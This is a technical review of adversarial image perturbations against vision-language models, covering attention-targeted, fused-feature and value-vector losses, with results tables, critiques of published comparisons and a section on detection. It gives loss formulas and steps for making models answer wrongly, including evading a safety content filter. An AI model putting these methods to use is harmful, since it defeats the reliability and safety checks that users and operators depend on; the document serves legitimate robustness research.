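Some models accept several images at once, and an attacker may control only some of them. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) introduced two perturbations that an attacker can add to any photographs without optimising them again for each new question. The researchers trained them with a budget of 12/255 on Mantis-CLIP, whose language model processes images and text with joint self-attention.

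The loss has five terms. The first lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the second pushes the model's internal states away from those for unaltered images. The other three concern attention. One makes the attention maps differ as much as possible from the original ones. Another, the "contagious" loss, rewards tokens from unaltered images and from the text for attending to the altered images:

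$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctg}}=-\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in N}a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Here $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads, $C$ contains the clean tokens, and $N$ contains the tokens from altered images. The last term reduces image tokens' attention to labels such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images.

In a causal model, a clean image can attend to an altered one only if the altered one comes before it. Consistent with this, the attack worked best when it altered the first two images and slightly less well when it altered the last two.

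The most relevant test is NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. On Mantis-CLIP, the attack produced a wrong answer 52.73% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. If the attacker altered both photographs, there was no clean image left for the attack to spread to, although the attack could still affect the text.

Ishmam and colleagues made the perturbations for Mantis-CLIP, but LLaVA-1.6 gave wrong answers 67.51% of the time when tested on them. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and there are no error rates for unaltered images, so LLaVA-1.6 may simply make more mistakes on this task, even without the perturbations.

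The benefit of the contagious loss is also uncertain. In the extended version of *LAMP* (2026), adding it raised a measure of the altered images' influence on clean tokens from 0.14 to 0.31, and raised success on the Mantis-Eval benchmark from 61.1% to 73.4%. But in the main comparison, removing it lowered success only to 70.32%, so the loss could add 12 points or only 3. On NLVR2, removing it lowered success from 52.73% to 49.33%.

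## Attacks on the features that cross-attention produces

Moving attention from a dog to the grass helps an attacker only if it changes the information the model uses to answer. The attacker can instead change that information directly by attacking the fused features, which combine the image and the question. The loss then contains neither the answer nor the attention weights.

### Pushing features away or towards a target

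Let $h(x,q)$ be the fused features for image $x$ and question $q$. An untargeted attack pushes them away from their clean state, and a targeted attack pulls them towards chosen features $h^*$, such as those for the same lawn without the dog:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|h(x+\delta,q)-h(x,q)\|^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\delta}\;\|h(x+\delta,q)-h^*\|^2$$

In both cases $\delta$ must stay within the perturbation budget. The gradient of the untargeted loss is zero at the original image, because the distance there is at its minimum of zero, so the attacker has to start from random noise.

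Neither loss requires the correct answer, and the attacker may not need to know the question. When a cross-attention layer takes the output of a separate image encoder as input, its keys and values come from the image tokens alone, so they are the same for every question. The question affects only the queries, and through them the attention weights. If the altered photograph gives the dog's patches the wrong values, the layer outputs the wrong content for every question whose queries attend to those patches.

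The untargeted loss has the drawback of rewarding distance in any direction. For a small change $\Delta h$ in the features, the answer margin changes by about $w\cdot\Delta h$, where $w$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the features. The cross-attention module in InstructBLIP produces 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 in total. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.006 with $w$, so a random shift would leave the margin almost unchanged. Although an attack doesn't pick its direction at random and the later layers aren't linear, nothing in the loss favours the direction from "yes" to "no", so the attack probably destroys information more often than it reverses answers.

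### Co-Attack, VLATTACK and VQAttack

In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) compared attacks on fused features with attacks on the separate features of the image and text encoders. They tested ALBEF and TCL, which both combine image and text through cross-attention, on visual entailment, using only pairs where the sentence followed from the image. The image perturbation was limited to 2/255, and the text attack could replace one word. The table gives the attack success rates.

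| Changed input | ALBEF, separate features | ALBEF, fused features | TCL, separate features | TCL, fused features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 31.78% | 42.28% | 18.98% | 32.91% |
| One word | 20.74% | 33.17% | 27.20% | 37.23% |
| Both | 39.53% | 52.72% | 36.60% | 49.92% |

Attacking the fused features instead of the separate ones raised the success rate by 10 to 14 points in every comparison. This advantage disappeared when ALBEF had to match images with captions. On Flickr30K, changing only the image made the top-ranked caption wrong in about 60% of cases, whether the attack targeted the fused or the separate features. ALBEF uses the separate features to shortlist captions, so an attack can succeed by damaging only those.

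The paper's own method, Co-Attack, coordinates the two inputs. Independent changes to the image and the words can push the fused features in conflicting directions and partly cancel out. Co-Attack first chooses the altered question $q'$, then looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises

$$D\big(h(x',q'),h(x,q')\big)+3\,D\big(h(x',q'),h(x,q)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of features. The first term is the effect of the image change alone, and the second is the combined effect of both changes.

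A year later, *VLATTACK*, by Yin, Ye and colleagues, extended the feature loss to every layer. Its image attack lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered features in each block of the image encoder and of the Transformer that combines image and text. It computes the gradient on a public pre-trained model and attacks versions that others have fine-tuned. On VQAv2, changing the image alone succeeded in 65.20% of cases on ViLT, which uses joint self-attention, but 25.04% on BLIP, which has cross-attention. The best earlier feature attack reached 50.36% on ViLT and 11.84% on BLIP.

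The attack also worked on NLVR2, a test in which the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true or false, so every successful attack reverses the answer. It succeeded 52.17% of the time on ViLT and 27.16% on BLIP.

If the altered image fails, VLATTACK tries changing words, and then both inputs together, querying the target model after each attempt. This raised the attack's success rate against ViLT on VQAv2 to 78.05%. In a human check, however, workers saw 650 original image-question pairs with the answers ViLT gave after the attack, and judged only 287 of the answers definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct.

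*VQAttack* doesn't need to query the target. It uses much the same feature loss, with a budget of 16/255, and adds a loss term for the answer. For this term, ChatGPT turns the question and the correct answer into a statement, such as "Yes, there is a dog". The attacker then hides the answer word and changes the image so that the pre-trained model can't recover the word.

An ablation compared the feature losses on images made with TCL and tested on VLMO-B, a joint self-attention model. The attack was considerably stronger when the loss included the fused features as well as the image encoder's features. The equivalent test in *VLATTACK* had less clear results. Using both encoders generally worked best, but which one mattered more depended on the task.

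The complete attack transferred best between models with the same structure. On VQAv2, it succeeded 61.32% of the time from ALBEF to TCL and 58.42% in the other direction, but only about 22% of the time from either to ViLT. These rates cover all question types, and the attack changes words as well as the image, so they don't measure how often an altered image alone flips a yes/no answer. The results table also contains an error. For attacks on VLMO-L, the rows for images made on ViLT and on ALBEF are identical for six of the seven methods.

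### Random questions in QAVA

*QAVA* applies a feature loss to the output of the Q-Former, the cross-attention module in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. In InstructBLIP, this output depends on both the image and the question. Zhang and colleagues wanted to alter an image so that the model would give wrong answers to questions the attacker had never seen.

They draw $N$ questions at random from the VQAv2 validation set without checking whether they suit the image, so a photograph of a dog on a lawn might be paired with a question about the colour of a bus. For each question, they run the clean and the altered image through the encoder and the Q-Former, and compute the mean squared difference between the two outputs. They average this difference over the questions and take a PGD step to increase it.

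The table compares this with the ordinary answer loss on two versions of InstructBLIP, one using the language model Vicuna-7B and the other FlanT5-XL. The budget was again 8/255, with 32 images and 50 test questions for each.

| Loss and questions used for the attack | Vicuna-7B, yes/no | Vicuna-7B, all | FlanT5-XL, yes/no | FlanT5-XL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.29 | 78.00 | 91.31 | 74.54 |
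| Answer loss, the 50 test questions | 71.13 | 42.41 | 71.63 | 40.91 |
| Answer loss, 25 random questions | 80.79 | 54.53 | 79.33 | 49.78 |
| Feature loss, the 50 test questions | 73.75 | 44.41 | 59.70 | 36.11 |
| Feature loss, 1 random question | 75.60 | 45.70 | 64.87 | 41.54 |
| Feature loss, 10 random questions | 73.83 | 44.85 | 55.42 | 34.31 |

With the feature loss, random questions did about as well as the real ones. With the answer loss, they did 9 to 12 points worse overall. On Vicuna-7B, a single random question was nearly enough, and questions written for the specific image lowered the overall score only slightly further, to 43.26. The outputs for different questions evidently change together when the image changes, as expected if the damage is mostly in the keys and values they share. Zhang and colleagues say they don't have a plausible explanation for why unrelated questions work.

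The yes/no scores on Vicuna-7B suggest that the model lost information from the image. Under QAVA, it scored 73.83 at a budget of 8/255 and 67.67 at 16/255, the latter close to the 66.8 that a model can reach from the question alone. The comparison is rough because the 32 images are a small and unusual sample.

The FlanT5-XL version scored far below that level in one test, with only 18.41 on yes/no questions with ten random questions, when Carlini and Wagner's attack replaced PGD. This attack penalises the size of the change instead of capping it. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, because its scores on the other question types also fell below 8. Such a low yes/no score would normally suggest reversed answers, but an attacker who doesn't know the question can't aim for the wrong answer to it.

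QAVA also beat a direct attack on VizWiz, where each image has one question. The direct attack, which used the answer loss with the real question, cut the yes/no score from 81.74 to 63.71. QAVA, which used the feature loss with ten random VQAv2 questions, cut it to 59.04. The direct attack looks weak, since Wang and colleagues changed almost every "yes" to "no" at half this budget, though on other models and images.

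With random questions, the feature loss beat the answer loss on all four versions of InstructBLIP but on only two of the four versions of BLIP-2. In the standard BLIP-2, the Q-Former doesn't receive the question, so the choice of questions doesn't affect the feature loss.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

An attack that ruins every answer is easy to notice, so an attacker might prefer the model to answer "Is the dog's collar red?" wrongly but still say "yes" to "Is there a dog?". In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) try to do this by treating the Q-Former's output as 32 separate vectors, called query outputs. Each comes from its own learned query, so different query outputs can describe different things in the image.

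The Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA) uses a Q-Former from an intermediate point in training, after it has learned to match images with text but before anyone has connected it to a language model. The attacker writes a target text, such as "The collar is blue", and combines three losses:

- A contrastive loss finds the query output most similar to the target text and makes it more similar still.
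- A generation loss raises the probability that the Q-Former's own text component writes the target text.
- A matching loss raises the score that the Q-Former gives to the altered image and the target text as a matching pair.

Each loss also pushes the image away from its original description. In an ablation on captioning, the generation loss contributed the most.

A second version, IPGA-R, protects the rest of the picture. At every step, it ranks the query outputs by their similarity to the target text and leaves the top three free to change. It penalises changes in the other 29:

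$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPGA}}+\lambda\sum_{i\notin S}\|z_i'-z_i\|^2$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the clean and altered versions of query output $i$, $S$ contains the three free query outputs, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. In one example, the attacker wanted a brown house to appear red. The highest similarity between any query output and "red" rose from 0.18 to 0.36. A boy in the picture was wearing a snowsuit, and the similarity to "snowsuit" stayed about the same.

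The main test used the GQA dataset and a budget of 8/255. Each of 1,065 images had a target question, for which GPT-4o wrote a false answer, and an unrelated question about another part of the image. All the models answered both questions correctly before the attack. The table gives the share of target questions that got the planned false answer, then the share of unrelated questions that the model still answered correctly. Chain-of-Attack, the competing attack with the highest success rates, optimises features from separate image and text encoders.

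| Model | Chain-of-Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.69% / 60.94% | 83.00% / 80.56% | 83.29% / 85.16% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.81% / 70.14% | 83.19% / 80.47% | 85.82% / 86.01% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.69% / 65.82% | 66.57% / 70.80% | 66.85% / 74.18% |
| LLaVA | 61.22% / 64.60% | 66.29% / 74.74% | 65.45% / 76.71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.55% / 73.99% | 53.90% / 82.25% | 52.39% / 83.44% |

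On BLIP-2, IPGA is barely more successful than Chain-of-Attack but preserves almost 20 points more of the unrelated answers. IPGA-R, which also penalises changes in the other query outputs, preserves a few points more than IPGA on every model, but it still makes between 14% and 26% of the unrelated answers wrong. The unrelated questions include yes/no questions, but the success rates cover target questions of all kinds, so they don't measure how often the attack flips a "yes" to a "no".

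Cao and colleagues call the attack black-box because it doesn't use the target model's gradients. But for the open models, they computed the attack with the same image encoder as the target. The attack succeeded much less often on 500 images sent to commercial models. IPGA-R produced the planned answer 16.6% of the time on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5, and more than 92% of the unrelated answers stayed correct. The best of the other attacks reached 10.4% on GPT-4 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5.

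The paper gives conflicting values for $\alpha$, the weight that divides the total loss between the Q-Former and the image encoder. The method description sets it to 1 for these tests, so that only the Q-Former loss counts. The list of experimental settings sets it to 0, which would leave only the encoder loss, although the same sentence says that the attack relies solely on the Q-Former. The 0 is probably a misprint, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to check.

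### Attacks on value vectors

An attacker can also act one step earlier by changing the values that attention passes on. The two attacks below do this in the image encoder's self-attention, before the image reaches any cross-attention layer.

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, started from the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024. CroPA uses an ordinary answer loss but makes the question as unhelpful to the attacker as possible:

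$$\min_{\delta_v}\;\max_{\delta_t}\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_v,\;q+\delta_t,\;T)$$

The image change $\delta_v$ lowers the loss on the target text $T$, while a change $\delta_t$ to the question's embedding raises it. The attacker then discards $\delta_t$ and keeps the image, which has been optimised against many difficult versions of the question. Mittal and colleagues reproduced the main finding, that these images work on more prompts than images optimised on a fixed set of prompts. The attack took over six hours for 50 images on one large graphics processor.

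They then added a loss on the image encoder's value vectors. It compares the altered photograph with a reference image that depicts the target text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}=\sum_i\big(1-\cos(V_i(x+\delta_v),V_i^{*})\big)$$

where $V_i$ and $V_i^{*}$ are the value vectors of attention head $i$ for the two images. The aim is to make the values alike. But the printed formula for the total loss subtracts this term, and since the attacker minimises the total, it would drive the values apart. The method makes sense only with a plus sign.

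Mittal and colleagues report that their changes to CroPA, which also include a better starting point for the noise, consistently made the attack more effective. They expected the value loss to transfer mainly between models with similar image encoders. For a yes/no question, the attacker would also need a suitable reference image, because a picture can't depict "no" the way it can depict a cat. If the question is whether there is a dog on the lawn, the natural choice would be a photograph of the same lawn without the dog.

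*V-Attack* selects which value vectors to change. Nie and colleagues explain in the supplement why they prefer values to the encoder's ordinary patch features. From the middle layers on, patch features develop very large entries in a few positions, which seem to carry information about the whole scene. Value vectors don't have these peaks. When they compared both with a word such as "bird", the values matched it more strongly and in a more clearly defined region of the picture.

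The attack runs the values through one extra round of self-attention to strengthen their meaning before comparing them with any text. It then moves only the values that resemble the source word, such as "dog", towards the target word. Attacking the encoder's last four layers together worked better than attacking only the last, raising the score on questions to LLaVA from 0.542 to 0.653.

These scores include half credit, so they are not success rates. A reply scores 1 if it names the target object, 0 if it names the original object, and 0.5 otherwise. An attack that made every reply irrelevant would therefore score 0.5, close to V-Attack's 0.555 on InternVL and 0.597 on GPT-4o in the main setting. The test uses questions that don't name the object, such as "What type of animal is visible in the picture?", rather than yes/no questions.

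### What the cross-attention module adds as a target

*QAVA* describes the module between the image encoder and the language model as especially vulnerable. Establishing this would require applying the same squared-error loss to the image encoder's output, and Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test. *VEAttack* attacks only the image encoder, which shows that an attacker doesn't need the module.

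Much of QAVA's damage probably arises in the encoder. Images made on the Vicuna-13B version of InstructBLIP reduced the Vicuna-7B version's overall score to 43.41, slightly lower than the 44.85 that resulted from images made on the Vicuna-7B version itself. The two versions use the same type of image encoder but different language models. On LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder and no Q-Former, images made on InstructBLIP lowered the score only from 78.32 to between 63.86 and 68.76, even with additions meant to improve transfer.

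At 8/255, the encoder-only attack by Cui and colleagues cut InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE by 18 points, while QAVA cut the Vicuna-7B version's yes/no score on VQAv2 by 20. The questions differ, so the figures can't be compared closely, but they too give no sign that targeting the cross-attention module has a large advantage.

Computing the loss on the cross-attention module's output takes less memory and time than computing it on the model's answer, because the gradient never passes through the language model. QAVA with ten random questions needed 6.3 gigabytes of memory and 387 seconds, compared with 32.6 gigabytes and 7,788 seconds for the answer loss on 50 known questions. Part of the time saved comes from using fewer questions. An attack on the encoder alone would also avoid the language model.

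The Q-Former may be more useful to an attacker as a guide than as a weak point. On LLaVA, IPGA produced the planned answer 66.29% of the time, compared with 47.04% for an attack that used only the encoders to match the image to the target text. LLaVA has no Q-Former, so the attack can't have exploited a weakness in one. The Q-Former's training with text apparently helps the attacker find better changes to the encoder's features, though IPGA also uses more losses than the encoder-only attack, which could explain some of the gain. For captions, weighting the Q-Former losses at 0.25 and the encoder loss at 0.75 worked best, and using either alone was worse.

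The strongest evidence for attacking features after cross-attention is therefore still the entailment experiment on ALBEF and TCL, which changed only the target of the loss. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked the same task with an ordinary answer loss, changing only the image at the same budget of 2/255, they succeeded 77.30% of the time on ALBEF and 72.47% on TCL, compared with 42.28% and 32.91% for the loss on fused features. An attacker who knows the question and has the model's gradients can succeed much more often by targeting the answer instead of the features.

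## How attention-targeted and input-gradient attacks compare

Attention-targeted and input-gradient attacks usually both compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the image's pixels. An attention-targeted attack also includes attention in the loss or uses it to decide where to change the image. A comparison should measure the effect of using attention, but most published comparisons also change several other things.

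### What a fair test keeps the same

The simplest fair test runs one attack twice, with and without the attention part. Both runs need:

- the same perturbation budget, and the same freedom to change all or part of the image
- the same amount of computation, since a step that covers three questions costs roughly three times as much as a step that covers one
- the same number of random restarts (if each start independently succeeds 60% of the time, an attacker who keeps the best of five succeeds 99% of the time)
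- the same questions, all of which the model answers correctly beforehand, with as many "no" answers as "yes" answers
- the same rule for what counts as success

The version without attention must also be a strong attack. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for testing defences, as summarised by Fox and colleagues, warn against too few iterations, badly chosen step sizes and losses that don't fit the attacker's goal. These mistakes make a defence look stronger than it is. In a comparison of attacks, they make the new attack look better if they affect only its competitors.

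In the Attention Hijacking experiments, the competing attacks can be unstable. On Qwen2.5-VL, VMA produced the target response to the original question for 85.6% of VLGuard images but 31.0% of VQAv2 images. Attention Hijacking reached 92.0% on the VQAv2 images, 49 points above the best competitor. Wang and colleagues ran no ablation on Qwen2.5-VL, so the optimiser could account for this lead. Some baseline figures also conflict. For what appears to be the same test on InternVL-2.5, the momentum attack succeeds on 14.2% of paraphrased questions in one table and 52.6% in another.

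### Results on four measures

The table gives one result from each of three studies, plus how much computing Attention Hijacking requires. The last column shows whether the two versions differed only in their use of attention.

| Measure | Test | With attention | Without attention | Otherwise the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the original question | JMTFA and PGD with BERT-Attack, ViLT on VQAv2 | 85.52% | 78.44% | No |
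| Success on unrelated questions | Attention Hijacking, InternVL-2.5 | 99.6% | 14.0% | Yes |
| Success on another model | SAGA with attended or random regions, captions from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 47.2% | Yes |
| Time per step | Attention Hijacking with one question, relative to PGD | 1.12 | 1.00 | Nearly |

Targeting attention helps little when the ordinary attack already works well. Attention Hijacking succeeded on InternVL-2.5 every time, with or without its attention loss. The Attention-Fool losses strengthened many attacks on image classifiers, though momentum often helped as much. The attack in *Forbid Your Attention* (2026), which removes a model's focus from parts of the image, had higher success rates on six open models than five other attacks, including APGD and VMA. But that comparison was between complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of targeting attention.

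The attention loss makes a large difference on other questions, and better optimisation doesn't reproduce it. When Wang and colleagues gave the momentum attack extra questions to optimise for, it succeeded on 24.0% of paraphrases and 14.2% of unrelated questions. Attention Hijacking without its attention loss succeeded on 90.7% of paraphrases and 14.0% of unrelated questions. These two attacks differ mainly in the shrinking step size, which evidently helps a lot with paraphrases but not with unrelated questions. An attack can also transfer across questions without targeting attention, as QAVA did by disturbing the fused features.

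Attention Hijacking has no clear advantage when its images are tested on models other than the one they were made on. Wang and colleagues made images on InternVL-2.5 and tested them on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. They report weak transfer for their own attack and for PGD, the momentum attack and VMA, but give no success rates. They suggest that an attention pattern produced in one model may not carry over to another with a different encoder and different attention heads. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks without an attention loss also transferred poorly.

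Models may also depend on different parts of an image. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes a test that divides an image into 7 by 7 patches, masks each in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. The most sensitive patches differed between models. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA's attention map may miss regions that matter to the target.

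An attention loss adds little time or memory to an attack. On one graphics processor, Attention Hijacking with a single question took 1.12 times as long per step as PGD and used 1.04 times as much memory. It needs no additional forward or backward pass because it reads attention weights that the model has already computed. Its 300 steps take about as long as 336 PGD steps. It succeeded on 96.0% of unrelated questions, compared with 1.2% for PGD, and giving PGD 36 more steps would hardly close that gap.

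The full version optimises for three questions at once, so each step takes 3.53 times as long as a PGD step and uses 1.42 times as much memory. Its 300 steps therefore take about as long as 1,059 PGD steps. These ratios apply to software that stores the attention weights. Some faster implementations of attention never store all of them, so an attacker who doesn't need the weights could run PGD with less time and memory than the figures suggest.

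### A stepwise comparison from a driving competition

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to make driving models answer questions wrongly. Each scene had six camera images and a set of questions, some close to yes/no, such as whether a collision was likely. The score rewarded wrong answers and penalised visible changes and added text.

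The team that finished third added one component at a time to an attack on the model's visual features. Setting each pixel's budget according to attention and the type of image region raised the attack's score from 50.23 to 52.62. Later, selecting influential questions and adding a loss on their answers raised it from 53.92 to 62.26. The answer loss appears to have helped more than three times as much as the attention-aware budget.

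The size of that difference is doubtful. The score of 53.92 is the same as the team's final result in the competition's first phase. The second phase used new scenes and added a hidden model, and most leading teams scored higher in it, so part of the later gain may be due to the change of phase. The team also varied other settings slightly between submissions. In its final version, the budget ranged only from 8/255 to 10/255, so attention could make little difference.

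The second-placed team concentrated the changes more strictly, confining them to boxes around the relevant objects, and its local score fell from 65.72 to between 47.53 and 50.15. The boxes didn't come from an attention map, but the result shows the risk of leaving most of an image unchanged when the model can find evidence in the unchanged parts. The winning team used no gradients through the target models. It blurred important regions and printed meaningless strings of characters across the images, which anyone looking at them would notice.

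### Are cross-attention models harder to attack?

Fox and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of a joint self-attention model (LLaVA-1.5-13B) with one that has dedicated cross-attention layers (Llama 3.2 Vision). They attacked both models on 500 VQAv2 questions using ordinary PGD, which does not target attention.

| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy | LLaVA, relative drop | Llama, relative drop |
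|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% | | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% | 8% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% | 10% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% | 12% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% | 23% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% | 41% | 25% |

The last Llama result comes from a separate run in which accuracy before the attack was 41.6%.

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in this setup because it never lost more than 10.4 points of accuracy, while LLaVA lost up to 36. They tentatively suggest that Llama's cross-attention layers and much larger training set helped. But Llama started with far fewer correct answers. It lost a larger share of its starting accuracy than LLaVA did at budgets of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and a smaller share only at the two largest budgets, where the changes to the image would be obvious.

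Llama's starting accuracy is also suspiciously low. Meta reports 75.2% on VQAv2, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own prompts, image processing or generation settings. With accuracy this low, the model may already have been answering largely from the question's wording, in which case an attack on the image could lower its accuracy only a little.

The scoring rule adds further uncertainty because it is particularly poorly suited to measuring flips from "yes" to "no". A reply counted as correct if it matched any of the human answers, contained one or was contained in one. "I do not know" would count as correct if even one person had answered "no", because it contains the letters "no".

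The attack was probably weak. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, yet LLaVA still got 51.4% of the questions right. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 2/255, although every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. The attack used 5 to 30 steps, while Schlarmann and Hein used 500 to reduce OpenFlamingo's accuracy to almost nothing at 1/255. The loss formula also includes the image and the question but not the correct answer, so it is unclear how closely the attack followed the answer's gradient.

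Even a strong attack on these two models couldn't isolate the effect of cross-attention, because the models differ in other ways. Llama has a larger image encoder, and Meta trained it on about 6 billion image-text pairs, far more than LLaVA was trained on. LLaVA has the larger language model, with 13 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. Fox and colleagues call the Llama model "Llama 3.2 Vision-8B-2", but it has about 11 billion parameters in total, including the image encoder and cross-attention layers.

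Other results don't suggest that cross-attention protects a model. OpenFlamingo has it and was easy to attack. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a content filter built on Llama 3.2 Vision, in which PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%. Comparisons between designs are mixed. The X-shaped attack reduced accuracy more on the models with cross-attention than on LLaVA, but VLATTACK succeeded more often on ViLT, which has joint self-attention, than on BLIP.

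A better test would be to attack two models that differ only in how they combine image and text. Böhle and colleagues trained such models to compare their accuracy and speed, but no one appears to have published an attack on them.

### Does the shift in attention cause the flip?

An altered image can change both the attention map and the answer without one causing the other. Damaging the dog's patches, for example, may change their keys, which moves attention, and their values, which changes the answer. Wang and colleagues found that successful plain PGD attacks shifted some heads' attention towards the image, but this correlation doesn't show that the shift changed the answers.

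Attention also differs between right and wrong answers on unattacked images. Jayakumar and Thilak measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5-7B's final text token gave to image positions on 3,000 POPE questions. The average was 0.0801 for wrong answers and 0.0738 for correct ones, a difference of slightly less than half a standard deviation. The absolute difference between the "yes" and "no" scores separated correct and wrong answers more than twice as well as attention did. If attention to the image increases after a successful attack, the increase may therefore be something that often accompanies wrong answers even without an attack.

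Ablations provide better evidence, but they only test whether adding an attention loss makes an attack more successful. The loss could help by steering the optimiser towards images that also have more damaging value vectors. More attention to the image is evidently not enough, since the version of Attention Hijacking that imposed an image-only pattern transferred poorly to unrelated questions. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge that their attention term could contribute little.

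To test for a cause, a researcher has to change the attention and leave everything else alone. The usual tool is activation patching. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the steps. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run it on a corrupted input, insert the stored output and see how far the answer recovers. With the answer margin $m$, the recovered share is

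$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{attacked}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A value of 1 means that restoring this component undoes the whole attack, and 0 means that restoring it has no effect. A head's output combines its attention weights and value vectors, so the researcher has to restore each separately to distinguish their effects.

Suppose an attack on the earlier example, which has one dog patch and one background patch, reduces the gap between their logits from 4 to 0.5 and the dog patch's value from 2 to 1, but leaves the background patch's value at −2.

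| Attention weights | Values | Answer margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1.93 | Yes |
| Attacked | Attacked | −0.13 | No |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.95 | Yes |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.49 | Yes |

Restoring either the attention weights or the values brings back the correct answer, so the shift in attention was necessary for this flip but not sufficient. Restoring the weights recovers 52% of the margin, and restoring the values recovers 30%. These shares need not add up to 100% because the weights multiply the values.

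Experiments without adversarial attacks suggest that both matter. In *V-SEAM*, Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA and InstructBLIP yes/no questions such as "Is the object red?" They replaced the output of the ten attention heads that contributed most to correct answers with the average of the other heads in the same layer. Average accuracy fell from 84.72% to 82.34% on LLaVA and from 87.04% to 82.26% on InstructBLIP. On questions about relations between objects, InstructBLIP lost nearly 11 points. Doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

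These ten heads clearly affect the answer, but LLaVA's language model has 1,024, and an altered photograph can disturb all of them. Wang and colleagues also found that attention layers mostly retrieved clues, such as "woman" or "ski", while the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had more influence on the final "yes" or "no". An attack could therefore leave attention in the right place and still change how later layers process the information.

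*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a test of nine models on pairs of images, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. The researchers moved internal states from the run on one image to the run on the other. Moving only the text tokens' states changed the answer in at most 2% of cases, while moving only the image tokens' states kept 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in Qwen2-VL. The image tokens evidently carry most of what decides the answer at the layer tested. But they supply both keys and values, so the effect could come through attention, content or both.

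*Seeing No Evil* (2026), which studies attacks on safety instructions, attributes its attack's success to attention shifting from those instructions to the image as the loss fell during optimisation. This is again a correlation. Because the attack targeted attention, one would expect attention and the loss to change together whether or not the shift caused the success.

### Tests that are still missing

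Tests on commercial models in 2026 mostly concern image descriptions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered photographs, such as calling a panda a dog. The researchers submitted the images through the ordinary browser interfaces. SAGA also fooled several commercial models, but its main test used captions too. A false description suggests that the model would also answer some yes/no questions about the image wrongly, but it doesn't show how often.

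No published study appears to have used yes/no questions to compare an attention loss with an equally strong answer loss in a model with dedicated cross-attention layers. Much of the method for such a test already exists. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used activation patching to trace generative models' failures in combining text and image to their middle and later cross-attention layers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a patching procedure that works on Llama 3.2 Vision, corrupts the image tokens with random noise and measures the change in the answer margin. A researcher could replace the noise with an attacked photograph, then restore the cross-attention weights and the values separately to see which brings back the correct answer.

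## Detecting and resisting these attacks

The operator of a vision-language model can try to detect and reject attacked images, or can make the model's answers harder to change. Both kinds of protection need testing against an attacker who knows about them and adapts the attack. Most of the tests below use attacks on the model's answer, and only the tests of ordinary image processing include an attack with an attention loss.

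### An irrelevant question as a probe

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacked images without using the user's question. The defender asks the model a fixed yes/no question about the image, such as "Is there a clock?", and the detector uses only the attention from the first answer token to the image tokens. Yes/no questions suit this purpose because their attention maps vary less between images than those of other questions.

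The main tests used a version of InstructBLIP whose language model has 32 layers and receives 32 image tokens through joint self-attention. Taking the highest attention weight across the heads for each layer and image token gives 1,024 numbers per image. The researchers trained a linear classifier on these numbers to distinguish 5,000 COCO photographs from attacked versions of the same photographs. They made the attacked versions by using PGD to target the model's answer, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

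The table shows how this one classifier performed on other images and attacks. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

| Attack | Photographs | Attacked images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the answer, 8/255 | COCO | 96.5% | 1.0% |
| PGD on the answer, 4/255 | COCO | 82.8% | 1.0% |
| PGD on the answer, 2/255 | COCO | 38.2% | 1.0% |
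| Carlini and Wagner's attack | COCO | 97.8% | 1.0% |
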